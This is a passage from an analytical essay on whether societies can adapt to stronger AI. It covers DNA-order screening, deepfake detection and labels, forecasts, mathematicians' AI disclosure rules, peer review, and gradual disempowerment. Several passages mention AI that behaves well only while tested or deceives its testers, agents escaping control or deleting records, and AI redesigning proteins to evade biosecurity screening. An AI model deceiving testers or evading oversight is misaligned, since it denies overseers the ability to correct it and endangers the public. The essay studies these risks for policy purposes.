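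Leading suppliers of synthetic DNA formed a group in 2009 and agreed to screen orders voluntarily. The US government issued guidance in 2010, but it didn't require its grant holders to use suppliers that screen until it adopted a policy in 2024, which was due to take effect in 2025. In May 2025 a presidential order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace that policy, and they missed the deadline. Voluntary screening therefore began well before the government required it, but a customer who wants to avoid it can look for a supplier that doesn't screen.

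Tests also suggest that a screening policy does not guarantee effective screening. In an experiment made public in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers filled them. Critics replied that the fragments were legal to sell and the customer seemed legitimate. This makes the result weaker evidence that individual suppliers were negligent, but the system as a whole still let the material through.

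Screening software can improve faster than the law. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) found that AI could redesign harmful proteins so that some screening programs missed the sequences that encode them. The researchers told the programs' developers privately, and several released updates before the study came out. The updated programs caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

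This is a good example of defenders using a buffer, since they found the weakness and distributed a fix before making the weakness public. But better software doesn't help if a supplier never screens orders, and repeated attempts can get past even a 97% detection rate. If each order had an independent 3% chance of slipping through, someone who placed 50 would have a 78% chance of getting at least one past the check. Suppliers would have to share information about refused orders to stop a customer from trying one supplier after another.

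Disguised test orders would measure all of this at once. A government could send the same kinds of orders to a random sample of suppliers every year, publish the share of orders they filled, and add new sequences as AI design tools improve.

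## Can people still judge what is true and what AI can do?

All four stages of response depend on somebody noticing a problem and other people believing them. Society relies on newspapers, universities and scientific journals for much of both. AI can overload these institutions or make them less reliable. If that means society takes an extra year to agree that a problem exists, the response in laws, workplaces and security will start a year later too.

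### Can people recognise synthetic content?

On average, people are only slightly better than guessing at telling synthetic material from real. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (2024), by Alexander Diel and colleagues, combined 56 papers with about 86,000 participants. The average accuracy was 55.5%, which was not significantly better than guessing. People did best with voices (62%), followed by video (57%), images (53%) and text (52%).

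These averages depend heavily on which fakes the researchers chose. When Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid tested people on carefully selected synthetic faces in 2022, accuracy was 48%, and it rose only to 59% after training and feedback. In a 2025 Microsoft quiz that used a broader mix of pictures, about 12,500 players were right 62% of the time. A future study could report a higher figure than an older one only because its fakes were easier to spot.

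A voice clone is harder to detect if the listener knows the person. In a 2025 experiment by Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Farid, listeners thought a clone and the real speaker were the same person about 80% of the time. They recognised a clone as artificial only about 60% of the time. A parent who gets a call from a "daughter" in trouble can't rely on the voice to tell whether the call is real.

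The results for text are more encouraging for people who have experience with AI. Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer (2025) asked people who often use chatbots for writing to judge whether 300 articles were written by AI. The majority vote of five of them was wrong about only one article. They had learned to spot favourite words and formulaic structure, so using AI seems to have helped them adapt to it. Most readers don't have this skill. Apparently some literary judges don't either, since Prospect's *Tell Me Why... AI has killed the author* discusses prizes going to stories that seem to be AI-generated. All these experiments used models that are now old, and newer ones may no longer produce the patterns that made their writing recognisable.

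Recognising synthetic content is also different from recognising falsehood. A charity may illustrate a true report about a flood with a synthetic picture, and a real video of one flood can mislead people if someone says it shows another.

### Do labels help?

When people can't tell by looking where a picture came from, they could use software to find out. One method, Content Credentials, attaches a signed record of which camera or AI tool made a file and how someone edited it. Another is a watermark, a pattern hidden in the content itself. Google said in November 2025 that it had put its SynthID watermark on more than 20 billion pieces of content.

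Much less of this information reaches viewers. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded a video from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, to eight social platforms with its Content Credentials attached. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would look. The publication Indicator posted 516 AI-generated items on several platforms that year, and the platforms labelled about 30% of them.

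The losses at each step multiply. If 80% of fakes came from tools that mark their output, platforms labeled 30% of those, and half of viewers noticed the label, viewers would notice a label on a fake 12% of the time. People who want to deceive can also choose a tool that adds no mark. As labels become common, viewers may assume that anything without one is real, which would make unlabeled fakes more convincing.

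Even a label that people notice may not have the intended effect. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) showed headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. The label "AI-generated" made people less inclined to believe headlines, whether true or false, though its effect was about a third that of a "false" label. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) tested AI-written arguments about public policy on about 1,600 people. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the arguments persuaded them just as much as they persuaded people who saw no label.

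In the first experiment the label lowered belief in true headlines, and in the second it didn't affect belief. Labels could still help journalists and investigators, who need to know where a file came from and will check whether what it shows is true.

### When real evidence is called fake

Fakes also make it easier to deny the truth, because once people know that recordings can be fabricated, someone caught on a real one can claim that it is fake. The lawyers Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call this the "liar's dividend."

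*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) reports five experiments, with more than 15,000 American adults, on whether politicians can regain support by calling real scandals misinformation. Participants read about a real scandal or watched a video of it, and some then saw the politician's claim that the story was misinformation. The claim won back some support among people who had read about the scandal, but made little difference among those who had watched the video.

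That is reassuring about video, but the researchers ran these experiments between 2020 and 2022, when few people had seen a convincing synthetic video. Public awareness of fakes has grown since then, so a denial may now be more believable. Teaching people that any video could be fake would protect them from some deception, but it would also make it easier for a politician to dismiss real footage as fake.

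### Measuring discernment instead of trust

Surveys of trust in news can't show how well people judge what is true. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025* found that 40% of people across 48 countries and territories trusted most news most of the time, the same share as in the previous two years. A rise in trust could mean that people had found better sources or that they were believing more fakes, while a fall could mean that they had become harder to fool or that they had stopped believing accurate reports about an epidemic.

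Researchers can separate these possibilities by measuring discernment, the share of true reports that people believe minus the share of false ones. Suppose a statistics office gives a random sample of adults a mix of true and false reports in 2026, repeats the test in 2028, and gets one of these results:

| | Believe true reports | Believe false reports | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
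| 2028, everyone more suspicious | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
| 2028, everyone more trusting | 85% | 55% | 30 points |
| 2028, better judgment | 75% | 20% | 55 points |

In the second row, a campaign against misinformation could announce that belief in false reports had fallen by a third, even though people had become worse at telling true from false. Emma Hoes and colleagues (2024) found something like this when they tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and similar measures in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. The measures lowered belief in true information as well as false.

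People are better at telling true from false than the detection experiments suggest. Jan Pfänder and Altay's *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (2025) combined 67 papers covering about 194,000 participants. People rated true news as clearly more accurate than false news, and they were more likely to doubt a true story than to believe a false one. So for ordinary news, making people more suspicious mostly addresses the smaller error, which is believing false stories.

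Discernment can stay the same while people end up with more false beliefs. With the 2026 figures in the table, if one report in ten is false, about 4.5% of the reports people believe are false. If AI makes fakes so common that half of all reports are false, that share rises to 30%, even though discernment is still 40 points. The office would therefore have to estimate how many of the reports people see are false. It would also have to keep some old test items as a fixed baseline.

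### What people think AI can do

People also have to judge what AI can do. In August 2026 Anthropic asked US adults and its own staff when AI would be able to do various tasks as well as a skilled professional. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do but disagreed about what it would do next. Among staff, 91% thought AI could make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

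The figure for the public probably overstates how many people hold that view. According to a Korean summary of the research, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the 10,980 adults could answer "don't know", 12% to 21% did so depending on the question, and the percentages exclude those answers. If they are included, only about a third of adults expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The 1,334 staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option.

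Anthropic's staff may be wrong. People who expect fast AI progress are more likely to join an AI company, and the staff's shares are worth more if progress is fast. But the staff also use the newest models every day. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, so the groups seem to disagree more about how fast AI will improve than about how it would affect the economy.

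Voters who expect little change from AI have little reason to support wage insurance or a larger AI regulator, and they may not listen to people who expect more. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025. According to Leodex's *Anthropic Survey*, only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, while 43% trusted independent experts. The companies see new capabilities first, so the earliest warnings may come from them and be widely ignored.

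But public opinion can move quickly. When pollsters repeated the survey in late September with a new sample of 7,613 adults, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery had risen from 39% to 44%. News coverage of AI's mathematical results at the time may explain the rise, but a five-point change between two online polls could also be partly noise.

People can overestimate AI as well. Over the Thanksgiving weekend in November 2026, rumours spread online that Anthropic had found a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break much of the encryption in use today. On the Monday, the company instead announced its quantum method for lattice problems. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that using this method would take a quantum computer with more quantum bits than there are atoms in the known universe, and that the encryption it would break is not widely used.

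### How good were the forecasts?

Forecasts test people's judgment more strictly than opinions do, because they can turn out to be wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, along with members of the public and "superforecasters", who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reports that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Each of these famous mathematics problems carries a $1 million prize. Ten months after the forecast came out, the mathematician De Bie described news about one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, as the culmination so far of AI's impact on his field (*On AI statements in mathematics papers*, 2026). If AI did solve that problem, or substantially helped to, it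 did so within a year of the forecast. Assuming the chance was the same each year, the forecast implied about a 6% chance of this happening in the first year. Events with a 6% chance do happen, so even then the experts were not necessarily badly wrong.

Another of the panel's forecasts looked too cautious almost immediately. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel estimated how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, a stricter test than METR's usual 50%. The record was then an hour and a half. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

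The experts' forecast implied that the time horizon would double about every seven months, as in the old trend. If it had doubled every four months from April, the record would have passed six hours by the end of the year. Like Cotra in January, the experts had apparently not accounted for an acceleration that was already visible in the data.

The experts have been revising their views, though slowly. In summer 2025, 38% of them thought AI's impact by 2040 would most likely be comparable to that of electricity, the "technology of the century", and by spring 2026, 53% did. The median expert still did not expect AI to outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation until 2050, assuming it does so this century.

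Other forecasters change their minds faster. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 after three months. He and a colleague had moved their dates later during 2025. A government that planned around such forecasts would have had to change its plans twice in a year, while one that relied on the slower panel would have been unprepared for the spring models. Governments would be safer preparing for a range of dates and deciding beforehand which test results would trigger action.

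Forecasts can also be hard to interpret. The institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, its first report on the panel, after critics objected to how it had presented the chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. Panellists had predicted how many of their fellow members would later judge that rapid progress had occurred, which isn't quite the same as predicting how likely it was.

### How mathematicians changed their rules

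In mathematics, the evidence of new AI capabilities was clear. Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* recounts that an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946. That was in May 2026, and on 1 August the company announced results on ten more problems. Mathematicians began to change their working rules almost at once.

Disclosure changed fastest. Abrishami (2026), in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, found that the share of new papers acknowledging AI had been only 4% in April. In August, 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. De Bie read every new paper in two fields during one week in September, 152 in all. About 35% reported using AI for the mathematics itself, another 5% had used it only for things like language or figures, and 4% stated that they had not used it. The other 56% said nothing. By late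 November about half of new papers disclosed AI contributions, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?*

These counts cover different fields and use different methods, so they don't form a precise trend. They also combine two quantities:

share of papers that disclose AI use = share that use AI × share of those that admit it

The rise from 4% to 25% could mean that AI use grew from 20% to 50% of papers and the share of users who admitted it also grew from 20% to 50%. It could also mean that the share who admitted it stayed at 80% while use grew from 5% to 31%. Only the first would be adaptation. An anonymous survey of authors could show which happened.

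Some of the change clearly came from people persuading one another. De Bie wrote to the researchers responsible for each of the 152 papers, and several promised to add a statement. The publisher Springer told his journal's editors that it would require AI statements on all new submissions by the end of 2026. That would be about seven months after the Erdős result, while MIT took almost 45 months after ChatGPT's release to produce a report on teaching.

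Mathematicians have found it harder to agree on who should get credit. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, dated 2 June 2026 and endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, says that results belong to specific authors, who take responsibility for their correctness. Thousands of mathematicians signed it, but Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* mentions several who refused because they would sometimes credit an AI system as the author of a proof. Most publishers don't allow this, on the grounds that software can't take responsibility. OpenAI named only itself as the author of its paper on the Erdős problem. According to Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), an OpenAI researcher explained that the achievement belonged to the whole company. Anthropic has listed Claude as an author.

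Mathematicians have less control over AI companies than over one another. On 11 September Tao (2026) announced a declaration on AI by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, mathematics' best-known prize. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which drew on more than 600 replies from mathematicians, asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. In late November OpenAI and Anthropic announced proofs of another major conjecture within hours of each other, so they were evidently still competing to solve famous problems.

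The new rules are a real and fast response, but they mostly belong to the stages of deciding and carrying out. Disclosure should help a referee decide which parts of a proof to check most carefully, but nobody has yet shown that papers with statements about AI use contain fewer mistakes or credit earlier work better.

### Rules that authors ignore

Elsewhere in science, rules on AI writing tools came earlier and seem to have had less effect. Researchers at Peking University examined more than 75,000 papers published since 2023. Only 76 disclosed using the tools, although 70% of journals had rules on them, according to Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026). Those 76 were about one in 40 of the papers the researchers suspected of using AI.

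The Scientist's *AI policies fail to reduce undisclosed AI use* reports that an analysis of more than a million papers found similar shares of suspected AI text in journals with and without an AI policy.

Authors may fear that editors will think less of them if they admit using AI, and the label experiments suggest that this fear is reasonable. Mathematicians may have found it easier to disclose their use because AI was supplying ideas that impressed colleagues, and because so many people started disclosing at about the same time. As AI use spreads, admitting it reveals less about an author. Nature's *Staggering 90% of biomedical papers now show signs of AI help* (2026) suggests that hardly any biologists can now look down on a colleague for using AI, since most probably use it themselves. But such estimates can't reliably distinguish papers that AI wrote from papers whose English it corrected,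 and only the first kind needs much extra checking.

### A growing pile of untested ideas

AI can also produce more ideas than scientists have time to check. Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 American and British scientists for *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu and colleagues, 2026). On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

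A growing backlog of untested hypotheses may not be a sign of strain, because an idea does no harm while it waits to be tested. Suppose a laboratory thinks of ten hypotheses a year and has time to test five, one of which is right. With AI it thinks of 40 and still tests five, so the backlog grows by 35 a year instead of five. If the scientists choose which to test at random, they will still make one discovery a year. If AI helps them pick the most promising ideas and two of the five are right, they will make twice as many discoveries with the same backlog.

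The backlog becomes a problem when people use results that nobody has checked. A doctor might prescribe a drug on the strength of a paper that referees barely read, or a mathematician might build on a theorem with a hidden mistake. Detecting this strain would require tracking how long checking takes and how many errors get through.

### Can peer review cope?

Peer review, in which other researchers read a paper before a journal accepts it, was never very good at catching errors. In 2008 Sara Schroter and colleagues at the *BMJ* sent reviewers papers with nine major errors deliberately added, and the reviewers found fewer than three on average. Any damage AI does to peer review should be judged against that baseline.

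The reviewing workload has increased. Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) studied papers posted on three preprint sites up to June 2024, and estimated that scientists who began writing with AI then produced 24% to 89% more papers, depending on their field and background. If everyone wrote 40% more papers and reviewed as many as before, each paper would get about 29% less reviewing.

They also found that good writing had become a misleading signal. More complex prose tended to go with better research in papers written without AI, but with worse research in papers written with it. An editor with 50 submissions and one afternoon could once use the writing as a rough guide to which deserved a careful reading, but now has to look at the research itself, which takes longer. Kretschmer (2026) argues in *On AI Disclosures* that mathematics journals should require detailed disclosure of AI use. His essay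 is part of a series that starts from the same imbalance, that papers have become easy to produce but are still hard to check.

Some reviewers have responded by handing the work to AI. The detection company Pangram Labs estimated that 21% of the roughly 76,000 reviews for the 2026 meeting of ICLR, a large AI conference, were written entirely by AI. This may be a sensible way to save time if the AI finds real errors, but authors expect an independent expert to have read their work. If many reviewers use the same model, they will also miss the same mistakes.

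ICLR had already tried a more careful approach in 2025, when AI gave reviewers private feedback on more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews. About 27% of the reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews, and assessors who didn't know which version was which usually preferred the revised one. The trial showed that AI can make reviews clearer and more specific, but it didn't test whether reviewers caught more errors.

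Software can take over some checks entirely. *No. 031* (Torres, 2026) reports an audit that scanned half a million papers and found more than 10,000 violations of the rules on conflicts of interest in peer review, which no editor would have had time to do by hand. In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean can confirm that each step of a proof follows from the last. Someone still has to make sure that the theorem given to the checker is the one the paper describes, and the Leiden Declaration identifies this step as a weak point.

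Mathematicians are also repairing AI's work after publication. On 24 October Tao introduced a website where specialists can annotate and rewrite OpenAI's mathematical papers, which had missing citations and unclear proofs and had not gone through formal peer review. This public effort may well produce better explanations than two anonymous referees would. But it depends on specialists giving up research time to fix a company's papers, much as volunteers who maintain open-source software have had to deal with thousands of flaws that AI found.

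## Would adaptation so far predict adaptation to stronger AI?

Suppose that by 2028 all of a country's indicators have improved. Its hospitals restore their records within hours of an attack, displaced workers lose less pay than they did in 2026, and people are better at telling true reports from false ones. The country has adapted to the AI of those two years, and people would naturally expect it to cope with the AI of 2030 too.

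Even a perfect record of adaptation so far is only limited evidence that society will adapt to stronger AI. Laplace's rule of succession is a formula for predicting from a run of successes. Someone who starts with no idea how likely success is, and then sees ten successes in ten attempts, should put the chance that the next attempt succeeds at 11/12, or about 92%. The chance that the next ten all succeed is only 11/21, or about 52%. The formula also assumes that every attempt is equally hard, but each capability increment brings a stronger system, which may be harder to adapt to.

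The case for gradual progress has five premises, and any of them could hold for past systems and fail for later ones.

| Premise | What a good record shows | What could change |
|---|---|---|
| Increments are small and visible | Past ones were | AI that speeds up AI research could bring larger steps, which outsiders see late |
| Institutions notice them | They noticed harms that victims could report | A system might behave well only while people test it |
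| Institutions respond in time | They kept pace with past increments | Progress could speed up, or hit several sectors at once |
| Lessons carry over | They did between the systems compared | New systems could fail in unfamiliar ways |
| Responses last | They have lasted so far | Stronger systems could get round them |

### AI as normal technology

The best-known case for optimism is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet, which took decades to transform society. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products, deciding to use them, and changing organisations and laws to suit them. Each stage can only happen so fast, they argue, so society would change gradually even if AI methods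 advanced suddenly.

One study of about 50 uses of software to predict people's behavior and make decisions about them, such as criminal risk scores, found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. More complex systems can fail in ways their makers don't foresee. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis that did well in its own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its signals was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which can't help a doctor who hasn't yet spotted the infection. People also used AI less than headlines suggested. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

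If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the growth of AI's time horizon during a three-year response matters much less than the growth in what people let AI do. They also expect organisations to learn through practice, because people will trust a system with major tasks only after it has done well on minor ones. For example, no one would give more important tasks to a robot that stole paperclips because its owner had asked it to get them quickly.

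Their examples suggest that this learning works better in some fields than in others. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and did well, while Cruise took more risks and lost its licence. Social media companies faced no comparable consequences, because it is much harder to prove that a feed harmed someone than that a car did. A country's success with AI in cars would therefore be weak evidence about its ability to handle AI companions.

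AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both the speed limits on advanced AI's spread and the claim that people can control it without first solving alignment. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that evidence of rapid adoption often combines trivial uses with serious ones. In one survey, most American doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

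Slow adoption doesn't protect anyone from criminals, however. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Thompson (2026) asked whether AI is normal and accepted the argument about jobs but not the one about safety. In their reply, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan agree that an attacker can skip the slow process of changing an organisation. They rely instead on resilience to deal with misuse, and their main precedent is the fuzzer, a program that feeds software unusual inputs to find its flaws. For years, fuzzers have searched for flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders had better access to their own systems.

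That precedent is encouraging, but the internet's early years were rough, and teenagers took down major websites. Kapoor and Narayanan also say that too many veto points and too much procedure have weakened the US government, and that it had taken no concrete action even on measures that both sides of the AI debate support. Narayanan was more optimistic about preparedness for catastrophic risks in his slides on the original essay, where he concluded that "we have work to do but we're on track". They describe their thesis as a prescription as much as a prediction, so it is more a proposal for how society could adapt than evidence that it will.

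They also concede in their guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself repeatedly, and that they would then probably be wrong "wholesale". Indicators based on slow adoption might look good until shortly before AI gained this ability.

### Can AI speed up institutions?

A more hopeful possibility is that institutions will get faster as AI improves. AI has already helped companies to patch their own code and peer reviewers to write clearer reviews. Language models have also helped Google's fuzzers find more potential flaws in open-source software.

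Evidence from governments is thinner. In late 2024, 20,000 British civil servants tried Microsoft's AI assistant for three months and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, according to the Government Digital Service. The Department for Business and Trade did its own evaluation and found no robust evidence that the time saved had made its staff more productive. A government tool called Consult was a clearer success. It sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. One official spending two minutes on each response would have needed about ten months to read them all.

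Sorting responses is only one part of making a rule, though. Suppose a regulator needs 24 months to respond to a new problem. It spends nine months gathering evidence, drafting the rule and reading comments, and 15 months waiting for the public to comment, the legislature to vote and companies to comply. If AI makes the regulator's own nine months of work ten times faster, the response takes about 16 months. At a four-month doubling time, AI's time horizon would grow about 16-fold during that period, instead of 64-fold. Speeding up the regulator's work even more could save less than one additional month.

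Narayanan and Kapoor often find the same pattern in their work on particular industries, where AI speeds up tasks that weren't causing the delay. Some of the remaining steps are slow for good reasons:

- Elections come at fixed intervals. Americans choose a new House of Representatives every two years, however quickly AI can draft a bill.
- A trial of a medicine has to last long enough for side effects to appear, and a court has to give both sides time to prepare.
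- People need time to find out about a new rule, argue about it and decide whether they accept it. A government that skips this will respond faster, but the public may refuse to comply.

Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their original essay that learning about societies often requires experiments on people, which societies shouldn't allow to expand rapidly. They present this as a limit on what AI can achieve, but it also slows the response to AI, because it limits how quickly anyone can learn which safeguards work. Attackers are less constrained because they don't have to hold elections or ask for consent.

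### Failures that nobody can learn from

Air travel and medicines became safer partly because the country survived each disaster and could learn from it. If a society needs 50 failures to learn how to control a technology, and each failure has a 1 in 50 chance of being too severe to recover from, it has only about a 36% chance of surviving all 50. Its record would look good until the failure it couldn't recover from. The philosopher Jedlička notes in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that societies have often corrected themselves in time, but warns against survivorship bias, since the societies that didn't are not around to be counted.

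Sectors that can each cope alone may also fail to cope when several are in trouble at once. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how smaller disruptions can add up, weakening a society until a single event causes a catastrophe. For example, hospitals, banks, courts and benefit offices might share a reserve of emergency staff that can help only one of them at a time. If each is in trouble 10% of the time, independently of the others, at least two will need help at once about 5% of the time. If each is in trouble 40% of the time, this rises to 52%. Trouble in each sector is four times as common, but the reserve is overwhelmed about ten times as often. The true figure could be worse, because one new AI model can cause problems in all four sectors in the same week.

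Society may also practise the wrong skills. Narayanan and Kapoor say that many people expected AI to manipulate elections, which hasn't happened, while the harm from AI companions surprised most observers. A country that had trained officials to spot election fakes would have learned little about protecting lonely teenagers from chatbots. General abilities, such as investigating incidents quickly and moving money where it is needed, should carry over better.

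One way to check is to time the response to the first incident of each new kind. If a country took 12 months to respond to its first wave of voice-cloning fraud, 6 months to respond to the first serious harm from AI companions and 3 months to respond to the first major accident involving AI agents, it would seem to be getting better at handling surprises. Faster responses to repeated phishing campaigns wouldn't show this, because phishing is a familiar problem.

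Systems that escape human control are a harder case, and Toner doesn't expect adaptation buffers to help much with them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue, however, that defences against misuse also protect against AI that acts against its developers' intentions. This is partly right. A hospital with good backups can restore its records whether a criminal or a runaway AI agent deleted them. But police can't arrest an AI agent, and the agent might run the systems its victims need to recover. Narayanan and Kapoor also support releasing open models to spread defensive tools and prevent a few companies from gaining too much power, but acknowledge that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

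They see an AI that deceives its testers as an engineering problem, and expect better AI to help detect the deception. But if detection falls behind, the practice meant to build trust could lead people to trust the kind of system Yudkowsky warned about, which behaves well only until it can get away with misbehaving.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

All of this assumes that institutions will keep trying to protect people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues in six steps that institutions might stop, even if no AI ever rebels.

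1. Economies, governments and cultures mostly serve people's interests today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People influence them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. As AI takes over the work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
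4. Some systems already reward behaviour that harms people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Problems spread from one system to another. A company that no longer needs many workers could use its profits to lobby against the taxes that would support them.
6. If several systems drift together, people may lose the ability to correct any of them. In the worst case, they could lose the means to survive.

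Citizens have the unintended kind of influence over their governments because governments need them to pay taxes, staff offices, serve in the army and mostly obey the law. A government that treats its people badly enough risks strikes, tax evasion and mutiny. If AI did most of the work, and taxes on AI companies paid for most of the budget, angry citizens would have less power to make a government change its policies.

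Oil-rich countries offer a partial comparison, because their governments depend less on taxing their citizens. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil wealth was associated with less democracy across 113 countries. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and found no such effect. So it isn't clear that governments stop listening to their people when they need less tax from them. Oil states also still need soldiers and officials, so we can't learn from them what would happen if a government needed neither.

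This outcome could occur without anyone wanting it and, according to 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, even if developers succeed in preventing AI systems from seeking power. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will first compete with teams of humans and AI. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but the AI has distorted the values behind their work, important work could move away from human values while people are still nominally doing it.

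### A ministry that becomes twice as fast

A hypothetical benefits ministry takes 24 months to fix a fault in its rules, such as one that wrongly stops payments to people who have just left hospital. By 2030 it has handed most decisions to AI, including which complaints deserve attention, and it fixes a fault in 12 months. By the usual measure of response lag, it has adapted very well.

But the response lag covers only faults the ministry has recognised. Suppose 100 faults arise each year, each does one unit of harm a month, and unrecognised faults last five years.

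| | Faults recognised | Months to fix them | Faults not recognised | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 80 | 24 | 20 | 3,120 |
| 2030, AI misses more | 40 | 12 | 60 | 4,080 |
| 2030, AI notices more | 95 | 12 | 5 | 1,440 |

In the second row, harm has risen by 31% although the ministry works twice as fast. Most of the caseworkers, who used to hear about faults from claimants and complain to their managers, have gone. The third row is also quite possible, since an AI with access to every case may detect a pattern that no caseworker would. The ministry's response lag is identical in both rows, so telling them apart would require an independent survey of claimants.

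Kulveit and his co-authors would also ask what would make the ministry act on a fault it knows about. In 2026 caseworkers could leak a scandal or go on strike, and ministers could not pay benefits without them. In 2030 claimants can still vote, but they have lost these allies inside the ministry. If many claimants have also lost their jobs to AI, they have less money and bargaining power of their own.

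Measuring the response lag could make this worse. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes institutions that treat human judgment as an expensive bottleneck and remove it. The remaining staff lose their skills through lack of practice, which makes it sensible to hand more decisions to AI, until people can no longer contest any of them. A minister whose budget depended on shortening the lag would have good reason to take each of these steps.

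### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička argues that such accounts describe feedback that makes the problem worse, but hardly any that would hold it back. People form unions, join protest movements and elect new governments when a technology threatens them. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on AI. Many of the workers whom AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. The European Union strongly protects workers, while the Chinese state tightly controls companies, so it would be surprising if all countries lost power in the same way.

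These are good reasons to doubt that people will lose power smoothly everywhere. But the screenwriters had leverage because studios needed scripts, and Kulveit and his co-authors expect this kind of leverage to weaken. The machine-breakers, whom employers needed less, achieved little that lasted. So people can still push back today, but that doesn't show they will be able to in 2035. Resistance would have to succeed while institutions still depended on people. Jedlička thinks it might, because people may act on the expectation of powerful AI before it arrives. He doesn't offer a way to predict when this would happen, and he accepts that conflict could leave the existing order stronger than before.

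Pensioners are another counterexample. Most do no paid work, yet politicians in democracies court them because they vote. This suggests that voting can protect people whose labour nobody needs. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and pensioners depend on officials and judges who are human. No country has run a democracy in which almost nobody's labour is needed.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to keep people in control because poorly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. They predict that more and more jobs will consist of telling AI what to do and checking that it does it. But they are sceptical of having a person approve every decision, because the person tends to approve decisions without really checking them, or else the organisation loses to a less careful rival. They prefer audits, monitoring and actions that people can undo. Market pressure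 should work fairly well for a company that pays for its own mistakes, but less well for the ministry, because claimants suffer most of the harm from its mistakes and can't go elsewhere.

### Testing whether people are still in control

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people could keep formal authority after losing any real influence. Real influence means being able to challenge decisions and change the arrangements in practice, and being able to regain that ability if it is lost. A law that gives every claimant a right of appeal is therefore poor evidence that claimants have real influence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that the losses may be too subtle to detect before people have given up their authority, so testing has to start early. Kulveit and his co-authors propose tracking human influence in each system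 directly. Three tests would be a reasonable start for the ministry.

**Can people reverse a decision?** If officials accept 99.5% of the AI's recommendations, it could mean that the AI is excellent or that the officials have stopped reading. To find out, an auditor could secretly add 200 clearly wrong recommendations. Catching 180 of them would show that officials check what they approve, while catching only 20 would show that human review is mostly a formality. The auditor should also file some valid appeals and record how many succeed and how long they take.

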